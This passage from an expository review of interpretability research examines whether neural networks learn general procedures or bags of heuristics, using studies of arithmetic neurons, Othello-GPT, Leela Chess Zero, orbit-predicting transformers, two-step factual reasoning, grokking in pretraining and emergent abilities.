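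Nobody has isolated the step in which the model combines two numbers into a sum, and evidence about that step would be the most informative. Finding the inputs on a helix is compatible with both explanations, since heuristic neurons also need some representation to read from. The model has a general procedure for addition if the neurons in GPT-J's layers 14 to 18 multiply waves in a way that works for every pair of numbers, and a table if separate neurons handle 6 and 9, 7 and 8, and so on. The lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest a table for the last digit, but that is a different model, and a feature that represents one pair of digits could itself be the output of a wave calculation.

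If a neuron's size rule is based only on the circle with period 100, the neuron should respond to sums from 78 to 92 and again from 178 to 192. If the rule is independent, there would be no reason to expect the second band. But a missing second band would be weak evidence against the helix, because the helix's straight-line part could suppress the repetition.

The way a model splits numbers into tokens probably matters too. Fu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on addition. When an answer took several tokens, producing each token required a sum modulo 1,000, and the networks learned circular representations. When each number was one token, several strategies worked, and the representation a network learned depended on the optimizer, the method used to update its weights. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both used only single-token numbers. Nikankin and colleagues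 acknowledge that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might give a different result.

### The same sum in digits, words and code

A general procedure for addition should work however the problem is written, as long as the model can identify the numbers and the operation. Two studies from 2026 tested whether models use the same neurons when the format changes.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared arithmetic problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each format, they ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, using only problems the model solved correctly. The three lists overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. The models kept nearly all of their performance on addition and subtraction when only shared neurons remained in the later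 layers, provided the shared set was large enough. Removing the shared neurons from those layers quickly degraded performance. Both tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact.

Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. When they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one, the model gave the right answer more than 97 percent of the time for addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent of the time for multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. They conclude that the model usually fails because the activity in a shared circuit is wrong, not because it uses a different circuit.

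The high recovery rates show that both formats use these neurons to express an answer, but they don't show that both runs computed it in the same way. The successful run had already computed the answer to the same problem, and the copied neurons are in the layers that turn it into output, so copying them may only have transferred the answer.

Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats. The figure was 53.9 percent for addition and between 20 and 25 percent for the other three operations. Partial overlap was much higher, so most neurons kept some of their rules.

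de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, included problems that the models got wrong. They tested 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 additions and subtractions written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian number words. The typical model solved 87 percent of the problems in digits, but only 36 percent in English words, 18 percent in Spanish and 7 percent in Italian. A person who knows the words would find "forty-four plus twenty-two" about as easy as 44 + 22.

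For each model and format, they identified the 1 percent of neurons that contributed most to the model's answers, correct or not. The set for digits shared about a quarter of its neurons with the set for English words, about 14 percent with the set for Spanish, and about 13 percent with the set for Italian. Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the correlation in Italian was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, these figures are quite uncertain.

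The same relationship held for individual problems. A model almost always got a problem written in words wrong when it made little use of its digit circuit. It was more likely to be right when it used the circuit heavily, but it still often failed. Circuit use predicted whether an answer was right about as well as the model's own uncertainty did in English, and clearly less well in Spanish and Italian.

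The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how much the formats share. Naganna and colleagues selected problems that the model could already solve in each format, while de Varda and colleagues included many failures, in which the model may not have used its usual arithmetic neurons. Together, the results suggest that these models have arithmetic machinery that works across formats but do not reliably use it. That machinery could be one procedure or a bag of heuristics, and de Varda and colleagues say that their method cannot identify the algorithm the shared neurons carry out. Both studies examined only finished models, so we don't know whether the shared neurons replaced separate rules for each format or served several formats from the start.

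## Networks trained on board games and planetary orbits

A board game has a definite position after every move, so researchers can check whether a network tracks the position and how it does so. The best-studied such network is Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million parameters that Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. They trained it only on lists of moves from Othello games.

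In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. Othello-GPT received each move as a single token, such as "A4", and learned to predict the next one without being given the rules or shown a board. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so it learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones.

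### Reading and editing the board

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) read the board from Othello-GPT's activity using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take weighted sums of that activity. Probes were right only 75 percent of the time when they classified squares as black, white or empty, but reached 99.6 percent in a late layer when they classified squares as "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player to move.

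A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network used the board information, Nanda and colleagues changed its activity so that it represented a disc as the other player's, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change. Li's group had already shown that such edits work even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the way the network gets from board to legal moves generalizes beyond the positions it was trained on.

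But the network doesn't always seem to need the whole board. From about move 30 onwards, it often got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may be enough late in the game, when more of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it probably uses more than one method at once.

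### Local rules for the board

In 2024, Lin and colleagues studied how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board and found many rules that each cover a small part of it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which extends their work, describes one such rule, in which a neuron in the second layer shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied.

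This rule is often right, because a disc placed on A4 may have trapped discs on B4 and C4 between it and a disc on D4. But the move may have trapped discs along a different line and left that row unchanged. The rule then shifts the network's estimates of some squares in the wrong direction, and the network takes more layers to reach the correct board. Lin and colleagues saw the estimates for individual squares rise and fall from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were combining many fallible rules.

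They also found neurons that detect the patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by two of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns, counting every square, direction and length of line. Neurons in three of the later layers detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly.

But individual neurons don't seem to implement these rules alone. Ablating a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 percentage points on average. If ten moves are legal, each should have a probability of about 10 percent, so other neurons must contribute most of it. In the last layer, ablating a pattern neuron raised the probability by an average of 15 points, so those neurons reduce the probability of moves that earlier layers made more likely.

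Lin and colleagues' best guess was that Othello-GPT uses a bag of independent heuristics, like the one Nikankin's group proposed for arithmetic. They could not rule out that it had also learned a single succinct algorithm. They studied only the finished network, so their results don't show whether the network had replaced an earlier method during training.

### Sixty moves in eight layers

A programmer would update the board after each move, which takes up to 60 steps. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and each layer can use information about earlier moves only from the layers before it. The network therefore can't take the fully computed board from the previous move and update it. Nanda and colleagues note that computing the board move by move would take about as many layers as the longest game has moves. Many rules working in parallel might therefore be close to the best solution available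 to a network with this architecture.

Parallel computation can also make an algorithm look like a bag of rules. In column addition, a carry reaches a column exactly when some column further right produces one and the digits in every column between them add up to 9. A circuit can check these conditions for all columns at once instead of passing carries from right to left. Someone inspecting its parts would see many separate local checks, although one short description covers them all.

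The pattern neurons fit this description well, because all 1,036 patterns follow from a single rule applied to every square, direction and length. The rule for A4 fits less well, because it is sometimes wrong and other rules have to correct it.

Bingbin Liu and colleagues studied the general problem in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). An automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that changes state with each symbol it reads. Each symbol acts as a table that gives a new state for every old one, and two successive tables can be merged into one. A network can merge neighboring pairs of tables in parallel, then pairs of the results, and so on. Each round leaves about half as many tables, so 60 symbols take six rounds instead of 60 steps. Some automata need even fewer layers. For example, a network can tell whether a light that started off is on after many presses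 of its switch by counting the presses and checking whether the total is odd.

Liu's group proved that such shortcuts exist for every automaton and showed that transformers learn them in ordinary training. The learned shortcuts were often brittle on sequences unlike those in training. The proof doesn't provide a practical network for Othello, because the network in the proof grows with the number of states and Othello has an enormous number of possible boards. It explains why a shallow network need not follow the game move by move, but it doesn't establish whether the rules in Othello-GPT are the best it could have learned. Training networks of different depths on the same games would help settle that.

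### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed the search and examined what the network computes in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it has a separate internal representation for each square of the board.

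In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about the rook move should influence its choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to each puzzle that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, then copied Leela's activations for one square from the altered puzzle into its run on the original.

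Copying the activity for the third move's destination, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Among all squares except the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, the largest effect averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50 percent to 37 percent.

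They also identified an attention head that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. One of the head's 4,096 numbers controls how much information passes between those two squares. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, which would lower a 50 percent probability to at most 18 percent. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92 percent accuracy.

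These interventions are good evidence that Leela uses information about future moves, but using such information is much less than general search. A search program compares many possible continuations and can look further ahead when it has more time. Jenner and colleagues tested only for the correct continuation, and mainly for its third move. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In 83 percent of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The interventions had weaker effects in the rest.

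The look-ahead also seems to use components that apply to many positions. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of the network's 360 attention heads link squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. These heads are more general than a rule such as "place the knight where it attacks two pieces", but the network may well use such rules too.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also explains much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, rounding each coordinate of a planet's position to one of 7,000 values. The transformer's predictions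 for new solar systems explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a small set of new examples, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. A network that already computes forces should need few examples. Yet even after training on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

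In a larger experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on about 9,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Searches on five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the test could be passed. They concluded that the network behaves as if it had learned separate heuristics for each task.

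The conclusion was similar for Othello. After fine-tuning on small sets of arbitrary labels for board positions, networks treated two different boards more alike if both had the same legal moves. This suggests the networks rely more on the set of legal moves than on the full board. Pretraining on Othello still helped networks answer new questions about the board. A pretrained transformer learned to tell which player had more discs with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for one that started from random weights.

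### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Fine-tuning a network to test what it has learned also changes the network. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which left the network unchanged. On 50 test sets outside the range of the original training data, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's predictions. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force much easier to extract.

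Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's representations of speed and distance. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This is a reasonable explanation for the network's poor force predictions in our own solar system. It doesn't fully account for the strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on systems whose stars had different masses.

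The probe may be able to recover the force only because the force is closely related to something else the network computes. Internò and colleagues did not test whether editing the force inside the network changes its predicted orbits.

### Ellipses as a general solution

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network's design led it away from Newton's law. Rounding each coordinate to one of 7,000 values gives the network thousands of unrelated symbols, so it has to learn from the data which positions are close together. In the original network, the best linear prediction of position from its representations of these symbols explained only 86 percent of the variation. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on unrounded coordinates, adding noise to make the models robust to their own errors, and varied how many past positions the models could use.

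| Share of variation that a linear probe explains | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 99.9% | about 90% |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 90% | 99.8% |

With 100 positions, the network can work out which ellipse the planet is following and continue along it. With only two, it has to estimate how gravity bends the path. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

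r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_previous + acceleration × Δt².

Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where gravity accelerates it inward at 1, and Δt is 0.2. If it is now at (1, 0), it was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), a point on the circle.

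The ellipse method made smaller errors over long predictions, so training put little pressure on a network with a long memory to compute forces. The original training data put even less pressure on it, because Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, which made every orbit an exact ellipse. They got the same negative result with pairs of bodies of similar mass, but two isolated bodies also follow ellipses around their common center of mass.

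Fitting an ellipse is a general procedure, since it works for every orbit of this kind, including those absent from training. A network that fails to learn Newton's law has therefore not necessarily learned a bag of heuristics, because it may have learned one procedure that works throughout its training task but is useless for predicting forces. This possibility also weakens the probe evidence from Internò and colleagues. A correlation of 0.91 means that their probe explains at most 83 percent of the variation in force, less than the 90 percent that Liu and colleagues found in the networks that fitted ellipses. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different test data, but it shows that a probe can recover force fairly well without this being strong evidence that the network computes with forces. Nobody has shown that the original network fits ellipses either.

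### A faithful map behind wrong turns

In 2024, Vafa and a different group of colleagues trained transformers on simulated taxi rides through Manhattan. The most accurate transformer chose legal turns 99 percent of the time, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map was full of impossible streets. They concluded that the transformer was very far from having recovered the real map.

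Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside that network. They could identify 99.6 percent of the intersections from its activity with at least 90 percent accuracy. When they inserted the representation of an intersection and gave the network a legal move, the representation of the correct next intersection was activated most strongly for 77 percent of streets.

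Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the illegal turns to interference. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and on unusually long rides the signal for the taxi's location can become weak enough for another intersection's signal to compete with it. Strengthening the correct signal made illegal turns much less likely. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations, so confusing two of them often does no harm. This resembles the grouping of Othello boards by their legal moves and shows that such grouping can coexist with a detailed map.

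The network also has one mechanism that favors legal turns at the current intersection and another that favors turns towards the goal. Removing the second left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach. In the training run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, the representations of legal turns and of the direction to the goal matured before the network could locate the taxi precisely. As with the parity tasks, this order doesn't show whether the network later stopped relying on any cruder rules.

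## Two-step reasoning, and the search for grokking in language-model pretraining

A network can add 5 and 6 modulo 7 from the two numbers alone, but to answer many other questions it has to look up facts stored in its weights and combine them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on two tasks of this kind and saw grokking in both.

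In a composition task, the network has to look up one fact and use the result to look up another. Given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with 1964. In a comparison task, the network has to look up two facts independently and compare them. Given that Ann is 30 and Bob is 40, it should answer that Ann is younger. In both tasks, the network has to answer immediately, without writing out the facts it needs.

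Wang and colleagues used random facts about made-up entities. For the composition task, they created 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained the network on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on some of the possible two-step questions that combine facts drawn from only 95 percent of the total. The network saw the other 5 percent, the isolated facts, only on their own. The out-of-distribution test used questions that chain two isolated facts. The comparison task had 1,000 entities, and 10 percent of its facts were isolated.

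An eight-layer transformer fitted over 99 percent of the composition training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, its accuracy on unseen questions about non-isolated facts was at most 9.2 percent. Accuracy on these questions became almost perfect after around 50 times as many steps, but accuracy on isolated facts was still zero after 2 million steps. The network trained on comparison questions also generalized late, but it did so on isolated facts too.

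### Two-step questions per fact

The delay depended strongly on φ, the number of two-step training questions per non-isolated fact. The composition results above are for φ = 7.2. When φ was 18, the network reached 96.7 percent on unseen questions before it had finished fitting the training data. When Wang and colleagues kept φ fixed and varied the number of entities, the delay in epochs hardly changed. They concluded that grokking depends on the distribution of the data rather than on the critical dataset size that earlier work had proposed.

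The two ideas can be reconciled, because both results fit the efficiency account of grokking, which Wang and colleagues also use to explain theirs. At φ = 7.2, a network that memorizes everything has to store 40,000 facts and about 274,000 answers. The general circuit stores each fact at most twice, or at most 80,000 items in total. Adding entities increases both totals in proportion, so it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. Raising φ increases only the number of answers to memorize, which favors the general circuit. Adding training pairs has the same effect in modular addition, where the general circuit has no facts to store.

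Raising φ also leaves fewer questions unseen. Each non-isolated fact can begin about 19 two-step questions, so at φ = 18 training included about 95 percent of them. Power and colleagues similarly found shorter delays when they trained on a larger share of a table.

### Why comparison extends further than composition

Wang and colleagues traced the composition circuit using a form of activation patching and the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate activity into scores for possible outputs. In the Barack example, the first five layers look up his wife, represent "Michelle" at the position of the word "wife", and pass on the request for a birth year. The last three layers use the name and the request to look up 1964.

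"Michelle" was already readable in layer 5 when grokking began, but replacing the activity there with activity from a different question had little effect on the answer. The effect grew steadily during grokking. The researchers measured this on training questions, so the network came to depend on the intermediate fact even for answers it had memorized. This is good evidence of consolidation, but it is less complete than the evidence from Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss, because nobody separately measured how much the memorized answers still contributed.

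The circuit explains the failure on isolated facts. Composition needs one store of facts in the lower layers for the first lookup and another in the upper layers for the second. Training encourages the network to store a fact in the upper layers only if some training question uses it as the second step. No question uses the isolated facts this way, so the network stores them only in the lower layers. The second lookup happens after those layers have run, and the network can't return to them.

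In the comparison task, the network looks up both facts at the same time in the lower layers, and the upper layers compare the two values. The network needs to store facts only in the lower layers, and the isolated facts are stored there too. In a harder version of the task, Wang and colleagues left out the attribute values of some entities and gave only some of their comparisons with other entities. The network compared these entities with each other with 99.3 percent accuracy, versus 33.3 percent for guessing, and it had worked out most of the missing values.

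In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the composition experiment with questions that combined isolated facts with the other facts.

| First fact | Second fact | Result on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not isolated | Not isolated | Generalizes late |
| Isolated | Not isolated | Improves later still |
| Not isolated | Isolated | Fails |
| Isolated | Isolated | Fails |

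As the storage account predicts, only the second fact must be one the network has already used as a second step. Zhang and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, in which the lower layers already find the answer when a question asks for a single fact. The upper layers only convert that answer into an output, so they are never trained to look up the fact. The researchers therefore trained only the upper layers on isolated facts, supplied as internal activity instead of input symbols. Accuracy improved substantially on the two kinds of question on which the network had failed.

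Both groups also made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, so that whatever the network learns in the lower layers is available for the second lookup. This allowed it to generalize to isolated facts, although in Wang and colleagues' experiment this took much longer than generalizing to the other facts.

A network can therefore replace memorized answers with a general circuit and still fail on questions that look to a person just like the ones it answers correctly. The composition circuit works for the facts in its upper store, so someone who tested it only on those facts would wrongly conclude that it could compose any two facts the network had learned. Larger networks in Wang and colleagues' experiments needed fewer training steps but showed the same pattern of success and failure.

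### Two-step questions in pretrained models

Wang's group trained small networks on random facts and controlled how many two-step questions the training data contained, and it isn't clear that pretrained models use the same circuit. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) nonetheless cites this line of work as evidence that large language models acquire multi-step reasoning in sudden transitions.

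*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions that pretrained models answered correctly and recorded the earliest layer at which each fact became readable. A model that composes facts one at a time should produce the intermediate facts before the answer. At the last word of three-step questions, the answer became readable in GPT-J at layer 5 on average, and the two intermediate facts only around layers 10 and 11. For two-step questions, the intermediate fact became readable slightly before the answer. The three-step result fits a direct association between question and answer better than a sequence of lookups. It isn't conclusive, because the method can read facts the model doesn't use and may miss facts it does use.

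A model may also learn to compose facts only if its training data sufficiently reward doing so. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on a trillion tokens of filtered web text. The test prompt included all the necessary facts. Three sentences gave people's birth years, and three more each stated that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people. No model reliably beat the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 percent when the prompt contained only these facts and the question, but they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also included 500 tokens of background text.

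These facts were in the prompt, not the weights, so the task needs a different circuit from the one Wang's group found. The models are also small by current standards and were only pretrained. Even so, training on a trillion tokens of text did not give them a dependable procedure for a very simple two-step question. Allen-Zhu recommends adding reasoning examples early in pretraining.

### A claim of local grokking

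Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalization in the pretraining of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on most of its text only about once. They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints and sampled 10,000 training texts from each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. They also tested the checkpoints on a benchmark for each area, after briefly training them to follow instructions.

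They counted a text as memorized from the first checkpoint where the model's loss on it was below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They set the threshold separately for each area so that 20 to 25 percent of the texts qualified before training ended.

A model can have a low loss on a text because it has learned to predict that kind of text, and the loss can even level off before the model reaches the text in training. This isn't memorization in the sense of storing individual answers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have called it generalization.

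OLMoE memorized different training texts at different times during pretraining, and its gains on benchmark questions were also spread over time. It therefore showed no global grokking, in which a model fits most of its training data at one time and improves on most benchmark questions at a later time. Gains in mathematics and code required more memorized texts than gains in the other areas.

Li and colleagues claim that grokking happens locally instead. They grouped training texts by the checkpoint at which the model memorized them, and benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them consistently. They then paired groups of training texts with groups of questions that were similar in meaning. In the mathematics pairs they show, the loss on the training texts levelled off before accuracy on the matched questions rose. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorized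 later.

The grouping method produces part of this pattern. If a group contains only questions that the model gets right from a certain checkpoint on, the group's accuracy has to rise around that checkpoint, whatever is happening inside the model. The length of the delay depends on which training texts the procedure matches to those questions, and similar wording or subject matter doesn't show that the model learned to answer the questions from those texts.

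### Shared routes through the model

Li and colleagues also looked for a change inside OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers listed the main experts for a text in every layer and called this list the text's pathway. They measured the difference between two pathways by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

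Early in training, almost all texts had the same pathway. The pathways then diverged, but after the model had memorized the texts, the pathways of texts from the same area became more alike again. Pairs of a mathematical text and a piece of code showed no such trend, so the convergence was not due to a general change in how the router assigned texts to experts. It was strongest in the early layers, while pathways in the final layer became less alike. A second measure showed that the experts used for each text also became more consistent from one layer to the next.

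Both measures closely tracked benchmark accuracy, with correlations of −0.93 to −0.98 for the distance between pathways and 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency. But each correlation uses fewer than ten checkpoints, because the researchers included only those after accuracy began its sustained rise. Two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points even if neither affects the other. The researchers did find the same trends in a second model, with 55 million parameters.

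Pathways show which experts the model uses but not what those experts compute. Two algebra problems could share a pathway because one procedure solves both, or because the same experts contain many separate rules about algebra. Li and colleagues did not run the nearest equivalent of an excluded-loss test, which would have been to disable the shared experts and see whether the loss on memorized texts rose. So the delayed gains are compatible with consolidation, but they don't show that one mechanism replaced another.

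*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) studies a narrower skill, which makes the delay easier to interpret. It follows five grammatical patterns in models with 35 to 130 million parameters and splits the test sentences by the models' exposure to them in the training text. Accuracy was consistently high on the sentences that stand in for training data before it was high on those that stand in for unseen data. A general grammatical rule may have formed late, or the models may have learned narrow rules for common wordings first and for rarer ones later.

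### What word statistics explain

Another way to look for a change of method is to measure how well simple heuristics predict a model's output throughout training. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small models and saved 73 checkpoints of each. Six of the models were transformers, six used the Mamba architecture, and six used RWKV, a modern recurrent design. They also analyzed existing transformers with up to 12 billion parameters.

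They recorded the probability that each checkpoint gave to words in ordinary sentences and tried to predict it from three quantities:

- the word's overall frequency;
- its n-gram probability, which is based on how often the word follows the preceding n − 1 words in a collection of text (here n was 5, so a high value for "America" after "the United States of" comes from counting that phrase);
- the similarity in meaning between the word and its context.

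A weighted sum of these quantities explained the most variance in the models' log word probabilities early in training, when the models had learned little beyond which words are common. The peak was between 86 and 98 percent, depending on the model. The share explained then fell sharply, most of all in the largest models, but stayed above 50 percent.

Even if the three heuristics explained 98 percent of the variance, the model could still be reasoning, because most words in ordinary text don't require it. Suppose one word in 200 depends on combining two facts, and the probabilities of these words vary as much as those of other words. If the heuristics explained none of the variance for these words and all of it for the rest, they would still explain 99.5 percent overall. A model could therefore switch from memorizing two-step answers to composing facts with almost no change in the percentage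 explained.

The figure also describes only what the model outputs, not how it produces it. A model with a general grasp of grammar would give high probabilities to common phrases too, because common phrases are usually grammatical. The unexplained part isn't necessarily reasoning, either. Michaelov and colleagues point out that it could include longer word sequences and aspects of meaning that their similarity measure misses.

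Over the course of training, the models' predictions first resembled plain word frequencies, then the statistics of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones got worse, especially in larger models. This looks like incomplete replacement, because late in training the models still gave common words more probability than the five-word statistics alone would predict. Michaelov and colleagues also cite evidence that circuits for word pairs persist throughout the training of transformers, although they become less effective and less distinct. The old rules seem to lose influence without disappearing, which puts the result somewhere between consolidation and accumulation.

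The largest models already outperformed smaller ones on standard benchmarks when the heuristics explained less of their output. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models had started to use more complex cues. Identifying those cues requires looking inside the models.

### Following circuits between checkpoints

Two studies from 2026 did this with OLMo-2, a family of open language models with public checkpoints. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gave the models prompts that either repeated a label or used each label once. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models could both copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoints, after 21 and 42 billion tokens. Disabling sixteen attention heads removed their preference for repeated labels. The smaller model learned to withhold a label when none was repeated later, between 315 and 839 billion tokens. By 630 billion tokens, the larger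 model could also use an item's class to find the right label with 67 percent accuracy, but the smaller model never could.

Both models still chose the repeated label at every later checkpoint, so new skills appeared while copying continued. This fits accumulation, at least for these skills.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how consistently a model uses the same components for different examples of a task. For each example, they selected the components with the largest estimated effect on the answer, then calculated the share of these that recurred in at least half of all the examples. If the model were coming to use one procedure for the whole task, this share would probably rise during training. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the share was instead highest during the first 32 billion tokens of pretraining and declined after that.

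That is weak evidence against consolidation. The model's accuracy on the tasks was close to chance for most of training, so there may have been no working procedure to find. High reuse early in training could also mean that an undeveloped network processes everything in much the same way, as OLMoE did when almost all its texts shared a pathway.

The finished models that Li and Subramani examined did perform above chance, and how much of a circuit recurred across a task's examples depended on the size of the components. With whole attention heads and layer blocks, typically 78 to 89 percent of an example's circuit recurred across the task. With individual neurons, only about 4 percent did. We would expect the low figure if the models used many narrow rules, while the high one might suggest a shared procedure. However, disabling the large components for one task damaged other tasks about as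 much, so these components are not specific to any one procedure. The two methods for estimating a component's effect also selected quite different circuits.

Few models have public checkpoints close enough together for this kind of study. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists 154 for each Pythia model, including many from the first thousand steps, but Olmo 3 has none between the start and step 1,000. SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens, so a narrow rule could appear and be replaced by a more general one between two checkpoints.

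## Emergent abilities: new circuits or effects of measurement

The gaps between the model sizes being compared are usually even wider than those between checkpoints. The largest GPT-3 model, for example, has 175 billion parameters, and the next largest has 13 billion. Across such gaps, a test score can rise from chance to well above it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of these cases and defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

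| Ability | Model family | Size at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

The word-meaning test shows how hard these jumps were to foresee. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. PaLM later passed the test because it was larger, without the changes they had suggested.

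Wei and colleagues stress that these sizes are not fixed properties of the abilities. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, did better than chance on a set of exam subjects for which the Gopher family needed 280 billion. Both used about the same amount of training computation.

If a model suddenly becomes able to add three-digit numbers, it may have found a general procedure for addition. Wei and colleagues already noted another possible explanation, that a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide small improvements until they add up. On six tasks, they found that smaller models assigned more and more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. They doubted that this was the full explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly correct.

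### How steady improvement looks like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, worked this possibility into a full explanation. They assume that a model's loss per token falls smoothly with size, so the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L.

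For an answer with five tokens, this gives the following scores.

| Share of tokens right | Wrong tokens per answer | Share of answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 0.1 | 90% |

The model in each row gets a fifth as many tokens wrong as the one before, so the models improve steadily. But someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the first model couldn't do the task and the second could. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this is false, but the formula still reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

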